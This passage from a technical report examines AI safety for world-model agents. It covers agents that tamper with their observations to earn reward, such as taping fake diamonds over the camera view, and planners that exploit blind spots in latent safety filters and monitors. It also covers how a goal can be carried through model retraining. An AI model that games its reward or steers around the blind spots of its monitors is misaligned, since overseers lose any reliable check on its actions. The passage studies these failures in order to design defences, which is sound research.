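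They also describe a grid world in which the agent sees four tiles at a time and earns a reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. Visiting a certain tile adds a picture of a diamond to part of the agent's view, as if the agent had taped it to the camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to cover the whole view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area. The tile acts as a delusion box, but here the agent finds it in its environment.

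Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly affects. An agent can have a reason to change a variable as a means to reward only if the variable lies on a path from an action to a reward. Such a path exists here because actions affect how the view relates to the world, which affects the observation, which affects the reward. Their design principles are meant to remove such paths. For example, to stop an agent from rewriting its reward function, they have it evaluate future states with its current function, so that it gains nothing from the rewrite.

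One of the two designs they consider for tampered inputs makes the reward depend on the whole history of observations and actions. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward for following exactly that policy gives no incentive to tamper. But designers who knew such a policy could program it directly.

The other proposal, from Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state, which in current systems means the latent state. A fake diamond on the lens then earns nothing, provided the latent state represents the lens and the diamonds separately. In the grid world, learning to predict encourages this separation. Adding a fifth picture clears the view and the agent sees the real tiles again, so an accurate forecast requires tracking where the real diamonds are.

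This solution makes strong assumptions about the latent state:

- The history has to reveal whether the agent is making progress on the task. If the model learns only to predict observations, it has a reason to represent progress only when some possible future observation would show it.
- The reward function has to interpret latent states correctly. Otherwise the agent can seek out latent states that the function misreads.
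- The model must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent must judge its future by its present model. An agent that allows for later changes to the model may have a reason to prevent them.

The first two are also this report's first two requirements. Everitt and colleagues reach them by asking what the agent would gain. Belief-based rewards can remove the agent's incentive to fake observations, but not its incentive to find states where the readout is wrong.

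Such states can exist without tampering. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its encoder and decoder tend to replace unfamiliar scenes with the closest familiar ones. For instance, they may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with walls from a training maze, so a rule against touching the walls would refer to walls that aren't there.

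### Penalizing the unfamiliar

Because errors are more common where data are scarce, an obvious remedy is to discourage unfamiliar plans. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this remedy to latent safety filters. In one example, a simulated car has to avoid two zones, but no recording shows it entering one of them. When the world model simulates the car driving into that zone, the car jumps to a safe place in the simulation. A filter trained on such simulations learns that entering the zone is harmless.

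Their remedy trains several networks to predict the next latent state. These tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. Let u measure their disagreement beyond the noise that each network expects. The filter then replaces the failure classifier ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε a threshold. A step with u above ε now counts as a failure, so the filter also avoids states from which such a step is inevitable.

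The test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. In 1,000 trials, the robot failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware filter. Safe completions rose only from 68% with the ordinary filter to 72% with the uncertainty-aware one, because the latter overrode 38% of actions instead of 7% and the robot ran out of time more often. Conformal calibration sets ε from ordinary recordings, so it limits false alarms. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any given share of unseen dangers, since nobody has examples of them.

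The score has to be based on the whole step, including the action, and not only on the predicted result. In the car test, a filter based on how common the predicted latent state was achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.94 for one based on disagreement about the step. Tian and colleagues also found that, in optimized plans, the distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training state distinguished failed plans from successful ones no better than chance, because the model predicted a realistic future for both.

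In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in the type of latent model that Dreamer uses. They started 50-step simulations from unfamiliar states in four control tasks. The error in the predicted body positions grew, but the networks' disagreement soon fell to its normal level because the simulations drifted towards familiar latent states. The model also overestimated rewards. Seo and colleagues' filter is partly protected against this fall in disagreement because its safety value keeps the lowest margin along the way, including any early alarm. But when Berger and colleagues started from familiar states, errors still accumulated without an early alarm.

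Limiting actions to the range of the training data is a cruder way to stay near the data. In the door task, the final plan lost 37% of solved problems with this limit, compared with 52% without it. In the cube task, the share stayed at 16%, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts.

A penalty on disagreement among five predictors raised success in the door task from 39% to 61%. Tian and colleagues raised it to 76%, without retraining the world model, by using a small network that estimates the sum of the actions between two consecutive latent states. The planner penalizes plans whose actions don't add up to this estimate, such as a plan in which an oversized action supposedly causes a small movement. This penalty brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost solved problems, and for one of them success dropped from 67% to 52%.

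### Correcting from new observations

After the robot acts, it can compare the prediction with what happened. This may be enough when mistakes are reversible. In the door task, a planner that stopped each search after ten rounds and got a second attempt solved 88% of the problems. Adding the extra penalty raised this only to 89%.

Observed prediction errors can also reveal problems that disagreement between networks misses. Cao and Bansal, whose filter widens its safety margin when predictions fail, simulated a car on a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions still agreed, so Seo and colleagues' disagreement-based filter did not detect the change, and the car crashed. The observed prediction error jumped as soon as the car reached the patch, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away from the obstacle. However, in a simulated arm task with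 a mismatched world model, the disagreement-based filter had the fewest failures, though it often left the robot stalled.

This approach works only after the error has occurred. A car can still turn after a metre of slippery road, but a robot that learns from a kitchen fire that its burner is stronger than expected learns this too late to prevent the fire.

Designers can also feed these errors back into training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes correcting the simulated outcomes of the planner's own action sequences and retraining the model on the corrected outcomes. Hansen and Wang send the agent where their error signals are highest, and they adapted their model to a new environment with as few as 50 real trajectories. Near a safety limit, however, the model may predict worst in the places the robot must not visit.

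### Errors that leave no trace in the latent state

Each remedy checks one thing against another, and this determines which errors it can detect.

| Remedy | What it compares | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement penalty | Several networks' predictions | Unfamiliar steps | Errors the networks share |
| Limits on actions | Planned and recorded actions | Unusual actions | Mispredicted sequences of usual actions |
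| Inferring the actions | Planned actions and those the predicted states imply | Predictions that don't fit the actions | Wrong encodings of real scenes |
| New observations | Predicted and encoded latent states | Dynamics errors, once they have happened | Wrong encodings of real scenes |

All four use only latent states and actions, so they can't detect an error about a quantity missing from z. The monitors in the previous section that use only these inputs have the same limitation.

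The planner may nevertheless exploit that error. Suppose the camera can't show how hot the iron pan is, and the temperature readout has learned to rely on steam. A planner that must keep the estimate below 250 °C will favor preheating the pan empty, because an empty pan gives off no steam, even though it heats up faster. The recordings contain plenty of empty pans, so the networks agree and the actions are ordinary. The model predicts images without steam, and the new images match. The first bracket of the error is zero, while the second grows the longer the pan stays on the burner.

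Comparing the camera image with the decoder's reconstruction would reveal some encoding errors, such as the wrong walls in Hansen and Wang's maze, because the camera shows the real walls. It may not reveal an error in the iron pan's temperature, because the reconstruction can be perfect at any temperature.

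## Does the goal survive translation into another model?

So far the robot has planned with a fixed world model. Designers who find errors in the model will want to retrain it, which can break a readout fitted to thousands of thermometer readings. They would rather translate the old limit into the new latent state than start again. Alignment researchers have studied a harder version of this problem, in which the new model also represents the world in different terms.

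### The diamond maximizer

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates the problem with an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power and should turn as much matter as possible into diamond. This goal is hard to specify, even though diamond is simply carbon atoms that are each bound to four other carbon atoms. The designers may be wrong about what carbon atoms are made of, which the article calls an unknown substrate. Even if they are right, they may not know how the agent's model stores carbon atoms, which the article calls an unknown representation.

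An unknown representation is an extreme case of arbitrary coordinates. AIXI, a theoretical agent, considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. The program that predicts best may contain a detailed simulation of the world, but the designers understand only its output, such as the predicted webcam images. Minimal linear models that predict perfectly differ only by an invertible linear change of coordinates, so a few hundred labels can identify a linear readout. But arbitrary programs with the same output need not have similar internals.

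Observability is a separate issue. If no observation could ever distinguish diamond from a good imitation, the two lie in the same fiber, regardless of how the program represents atoms.

The goal can also fail when the designers don't know what matter is made of. Suppose they know about atoms but not nuclei, and they allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. Every hypothesis marks carbon as type 6 and lists each atom's bonds, so the readout can measure diamond by counting atoms. But real matter obeys quantum mechanics. According to Arbital, the simplest permitted explanation of quantum experiments would probably be an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe that supposedly contains this computer. Its model would predict well and its readout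 would count type-6 atoms correctly, but the carbon in front of the webcam would exist in the model only as patterns in the computer's memory, which the readout ignores.

A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and would count those instead. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says that nobody has a general formula for it. This is hard partly because a finer model makes distinctions the old goal didn't address. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Whether the goal should count it as carbon is a decision that more evidence about the atom can't settle. Similarly, a robot with the goal "don't burn the food" may learn a model that separates browning from charring, and somebody then has to decide whether a dark crust counts as burnt.

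The article discusses several remedies. Designers could restrict the agent to models that people can read, then search them for something that fits a structural description of diamond, much as Hibbard proposed to do with specifications. They could define diamonds as whatever causes labelled pictures of diamonds. Or the agent could ask its programmers about unclear cases, but then its model needs a variable for "programmer", which may also be missing.

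According to unsigned comments below the article, the problem is an artefact of the example, because nobody would write a practical goal directly into a hand-made model of physics. An agent that learned from its observations what "programmer" refers to could update that reference along with its physics. This is a good reply for familiar cases. Designers who refit a temperature readout from labels after each retraining don't need to know what heat is made of. But labels from familiar cases don't settle how the goal applies to distinctions that the new model introduces. Arbital also expects an agent to find a more efficient representation of diamonds long before it discovers new physics, so retraining can cause the problem even if the substrate never changes.

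How hard the translation is depends on how the old concept relates to the new ones. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis, distinguishes three cases:

- A bridge law connects the two models. For example, physicists can compute a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules.
- Many different new states realize one old state, as many patterns of brain activity can all be pain. A readout can handle this in principle, since it may assign one value to many latent states, but somebody has to find out which ones.
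- The new theory has no concept that matches the old one. Then there is no correct readout to find.

Pärnpuu also reports that Armstrong ranks the possible changes to an agent's goal and considers a lot of noise the worst, because people would have difficulty detecting it. However, people will probably notice within a day if a kitchen robot's temperature estimates become random, but may not if it underestimates only the temperature of thick pans by 30 °C.

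### Goals that depend on a person's own model

The old model can also be in a person's head. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth notes that people care about things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are variables in their own models of the world rather than sensory data. They care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates of them. An AI that learns from people's rankings of pictures of possible worlds may miss this. If people notice mass killings only when a picture shows the graves, the AI may learn to keep killings out of the pictures.

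But a variable in a person's model may correspond to nothing. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts this person's model may predict badly. If the AI uses a better model that has no variable for ghosts, the person's goal is undefined in that model. The pointers problem is to define what it means for a variable in a person's model to correspond to something in the world or in another model, and to find what each variable corresponds to. Some variables clearly correspond to something. Trees are a repeating pattern, so examining one helps to predict others, and an AI with very different concepts could discover that pattern too.

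The ghost example may exaggerate the difficulty. Most of what people value doesn't depend on ghosts, so someone who stops believing in them can go on much as before. The change is harder for someone whose whole morality rests on a belief in the spirits of their ancestors, and who wouldn't trust their own first reaction to losing that belief.

Demski's less exotic example is depression, which people think of as one condition but which may be a cluster of problems that reinforce each other. An AI that models each problem separately could treat them better than people can, yet it would have no variable for depression. Convincing people that depression has been cured would be the wrong goal for it. Demski proposes using people's own beliefs as the standard. A patient can believe that a good psychiatrist judges depression more accurately than the patient does, so an AI could use whichever model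 people would expect to track the things they care about. Demski also distinguishes this mismatch of concepts from other problems, such as inferring values from behaviour and preventing an AI from manipulating people into values that are easier to satisfy.

In a review of Wentworth's essay, Kosoy objects that it doesn't account for people learning, and argues that a person's model is better seen as a starting point that allows for many possible worlds. Kosoy therefore starts from a deliberately vague model with states S₀ and a reward r. Each detailed hypothesis has its own states S and an interpretation map ι from S to S₀, which must be consistent with how the states change. The reward of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)), so it is defined under every hypothesis before the agent learns which one is true. In the kitchen example, the vague model might specify only that a pan can overheat, while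 the hypotheses differ about metals and flames.

This works as long as the vague model is loose enough to fit whatever the agent discovers, because the vague model never changes. If it contains ghosts, every detailed hypothesis has to contain them too.

### Matching models by their behaviour

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how to translate a goal between two models with finitely many states by comparing the models' behavior. Each model has a transition matrix Tˣ for every action x, and a matrix A with the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The translation φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new state's utility is the average of the old utility U over that distribution, written U∘φ.

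To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map ψ in the other direction and requires that each model can simulate the other. For every action x,

T₁ˣ ≈ ψ T₀ˣ φ and A₁ ≈ A₀ φ,

and the same has to hold with the models exchanged. A computer searches for the φ and ψ with the smallest total mismatch, which is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

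In de Blanc's test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that there are five cells. The best translation from ten searches matches the ends with the ends and splits the new middle cell about equally between the two old inner cells. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which preserves the goal. The result would be less clear if the agent had wanted to be in the third of the four cells. The same translation would then give the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, although nobody chose that value for the middle cell.

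A burner with an indicator light shows when there is only one way to match the old model's states to the retrained model's. In the old model, the burner is on or off, and the goal is "off". Pressing the knob switches the state, and waiting changes nothing. The light is lit 90% of the time when the burner is on and 10% of the time when it is off. The retrained model has two states, 1 and 2. Pressing and waiting have the same effects as in the old model, and the light is mostly lit in state 1.

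| Light lit in state 1 / state 2 | Mismatch if 1 = on, 2 = off | Mismatch if 1 = off, 2 = on |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0 | 10 bits |
| 51% / 49% | 0 | 0.005 bits |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |

Each row assumes that the old model gives the light the same probabilities. Both matches reproduce the effects of pressing and waiting perfectly, because the two actions affect the states symmetrically. Only the light can distinguish the matches. If it gives no information, they fit equally well, but one translates the goal as "be in state 2" and the other as "be in state 1", the state in which the burner is on. If it gives very little information, small errors in the learned matrices could determine which match is chosen.

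An exact tie like this requires states that no experiment can distinguish. If two different one-to-one matches both fit, some old states could be swapped without changing any transition or reading, so each state would behave exactly like the one that replaced it. But indistinguishable states don't always produce a tie. If the knob could only turn the burner off, turning it would lead to the same state from either starting point, which would identify "off" even if the light were useless. However, a model that learned only to predict the light would then not need to represent the burner.

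De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. It also always returns some translation, even for an old concept that refers to nothing, so designers would have to treat a large remaining mismatch as a warning.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

Some concepts may be certain to have a translation whatever the other model looks like. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two models that make the same predictions about two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables. Two properties matter:

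- A variable is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known, so it accounts for everything the two parts have in common.
- A variable is redundant if X₁ alone determines it and X₂ alone determines it too.

A natural latent has both properties. The temperature of a gas is close to being one. It can be estimated precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

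Wentworth and Lorell prove that every mediator determines every redundant variable. Intuitively, whatever X₁ and X₂ both reveal is information they share, and the mediator must contain all of that information. A natural latent in one model is therefore a function of the latent variables in any other model, provided those variables mediate between X₁ and X₂.

Among mediators, only natural latents come with this guarantee. The other model might use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since conditioning on X₁ trivially makes X₁ and X₂ independent. A variable that is a function of every possible mediator must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which makes it redundant.

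The theorem also holds approximately. If the mediator is off by ε bits, and each part leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable, then the mediator leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about it. In the paper's example, somebody flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias is unknown, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent once it is known. Whether heads or tails form the majority is approximately redundant, since both batches usually agree. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits and comes mainly from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up some 6% of the possibilities. With ε = 0, the theorem guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

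For a safety limit on overheating to carry over to another model, "overheated" only has to be redundant, as long as the new latent state is a mediator. Suppose each half of an infrared image shows whether the pan is overheated, which makes this information redundant. Any latent state that fully explains what the halves have in common (a mediator) must then contain it. This isn't guaranteed for ordinary images of an iron pan, because neither half shows the temperature.

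Even with infrared images, a latent state can satisfy the approximate guarantee without containing any information about a rare danger. If the pan is overheated in 1% of the recordings, the uncertainty about overheating is only 0.08 bits before the latent state is considered, so a latent state that contained nothing about temperature would still satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits.

The theorem also assumes that the two models make identical predictions, but designers retrain a model to change its predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that even small differences between models can greatly change their natural latents. In its example, a channel transmits a million random bits. One model assigns almost all its probability to the output equaling the input, and the other to the output being unrelated noise, but each gives the opposite case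 a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence are enough to turn one model into the other. Yet the whole million-bit message is an approximate natural latent in the first model, while the natural latent in the second is empty.

One reply in the discussion is that such a change is appropriate, because a short but decisive experiment can rightly overturn a person's concepts. Another is that two models trained on similar data would rarely differ in this way. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a bound for one way of constructing the latent variable. They call the bound mediocre because it weakens as the number of observed variables grows.

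### Do learned models converge?

Translation might be easy even without a theorem if different networks learned the same concepts. Huh and colleagues proposed in their 2024 Platonic Representation Hypothesis that networks become more similar as they grow because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite this hypothesis as evidence that concepts converge in practice.

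Part of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that common similarity scores rise with the number of coordinates, even for unrelated networks. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's inputs to find the score that chance would produce, and when they corrected for it, the convergence in global measures largely disappeared. Networks still agreed about which inputs are close neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

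*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so structure and distance need separate tests at both scales. If only neighbours carry over to a new model, it may still identify which scenes most resemble a goal photograph, but a threshold on distance to an example violation would need recalibration.

A more direct test connects two world models. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of predictor on top of different frozen image encoders. They then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters at the joins. With DINOv2 as the first model's encoder and SigLIP as the second's, the combined model solved 90% of tasks in a simple maze and 62% in a harder environment with a wall.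 Alone, each of the two models solved all the maze tasks and 86–90% of the wall tasks. When the first half came from a model that used a third encoder, MAE, success in the wall environment fell to 0–2%, although the MAE model alone solved more than half of the tasks there.

Li and colleagues suggest that an adapter can align two latent spaces but can't supply information that the first half lacks. A fourth model, built on an encoder with a different architecture, never became similar to the others.

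*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules and materials. On familiar kinds of input, models that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to the best model's. Training data influenced this similarity more than architecture did. On very unfamiliar structures, nearly all the models collapsed to similar representations that contained little information. So two models can agree in an unfamiliar situation because both have lost the same distinctions.

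Networks may converge only because they share training data and a bias toward simple solutions, which would also explain these results. Most image and language models learn from what people chose to write about or to photograph with cameras built for human eyes. A model of protein folding or of galaxies might learn quite different concepts. Even physics doesn't provide one obvious set of concepts, since physicists have to choose which details to average over when they derive temperature from the motion of molecules.

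The cause of convergence matters less for retraining than for understanding an alien mind. The kitchen robot's old and new models learn from images of the same kitchen taken by the same camera, so shared data may be enough to keep them similar. But the similarity could end when the designers replace the camera or the architecture. Neither explanation of convergence implies that a small component of the latent state, such as the pan's temperature, will carry over.

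### Keeping a limit through retraining

Each approach would need something that designers of a large neural world model don't yet have in general:

| Approach | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Searching for a described structure | A readable model, and a description that fits exactly one part of every version |
| Using people's beliefs as the standard | A way to establish which model people would trust, including for cases they have never considered |
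| De Blanc's matching | A search that works for large continuous models, and behaviour that distinguishes the relevant states |
| Natural latents | Two observations that each reveal the quantity, a latent state that mediates between them, and a useful bound for models that predict differently |
| Relying on convergence | Evidence about the goal quantity itself, in the states to which the robot steers |

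None of them runs both models on the same recordings, which the designers of the kitchen robot can do. The designers can then use the old readout r to label any number of images without a thermometer, and fit a new readout r′ to these labels. An exact copy of r exists unless the new encoder assigns the same latent state to scenes that r distinguished, such as a pan after two minutes on the flame and the same pan after eight.

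For an image with old latent state z and new latent state z′, the error of the copy is

r′(z′) − q(s) = [r′(z′) − r(z)] + [r(z) − q(s)].

The designers can measure the first bracket on any recording. The second is the old readout's own error, which the copy inherits. If they retrained the model because the old readout relied on steam, the copy will repeat that mistake. Errors can also accumulate: ten retrainings that each shift the estimate by 2 °C in the same direction move the limit by 20 °C, even though each copy closely matches the one before it.

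Comparing the newest readout with the first one would reveal that drift, but only on recordings the designers kept. It would not reveal an error the first readout already had. To find such an error, the designers need evidence from outside both models. After each retraining, somebody could heat a few pans of different thickness to near 250 °C in front of the camera and check the new readout against a thermometer.
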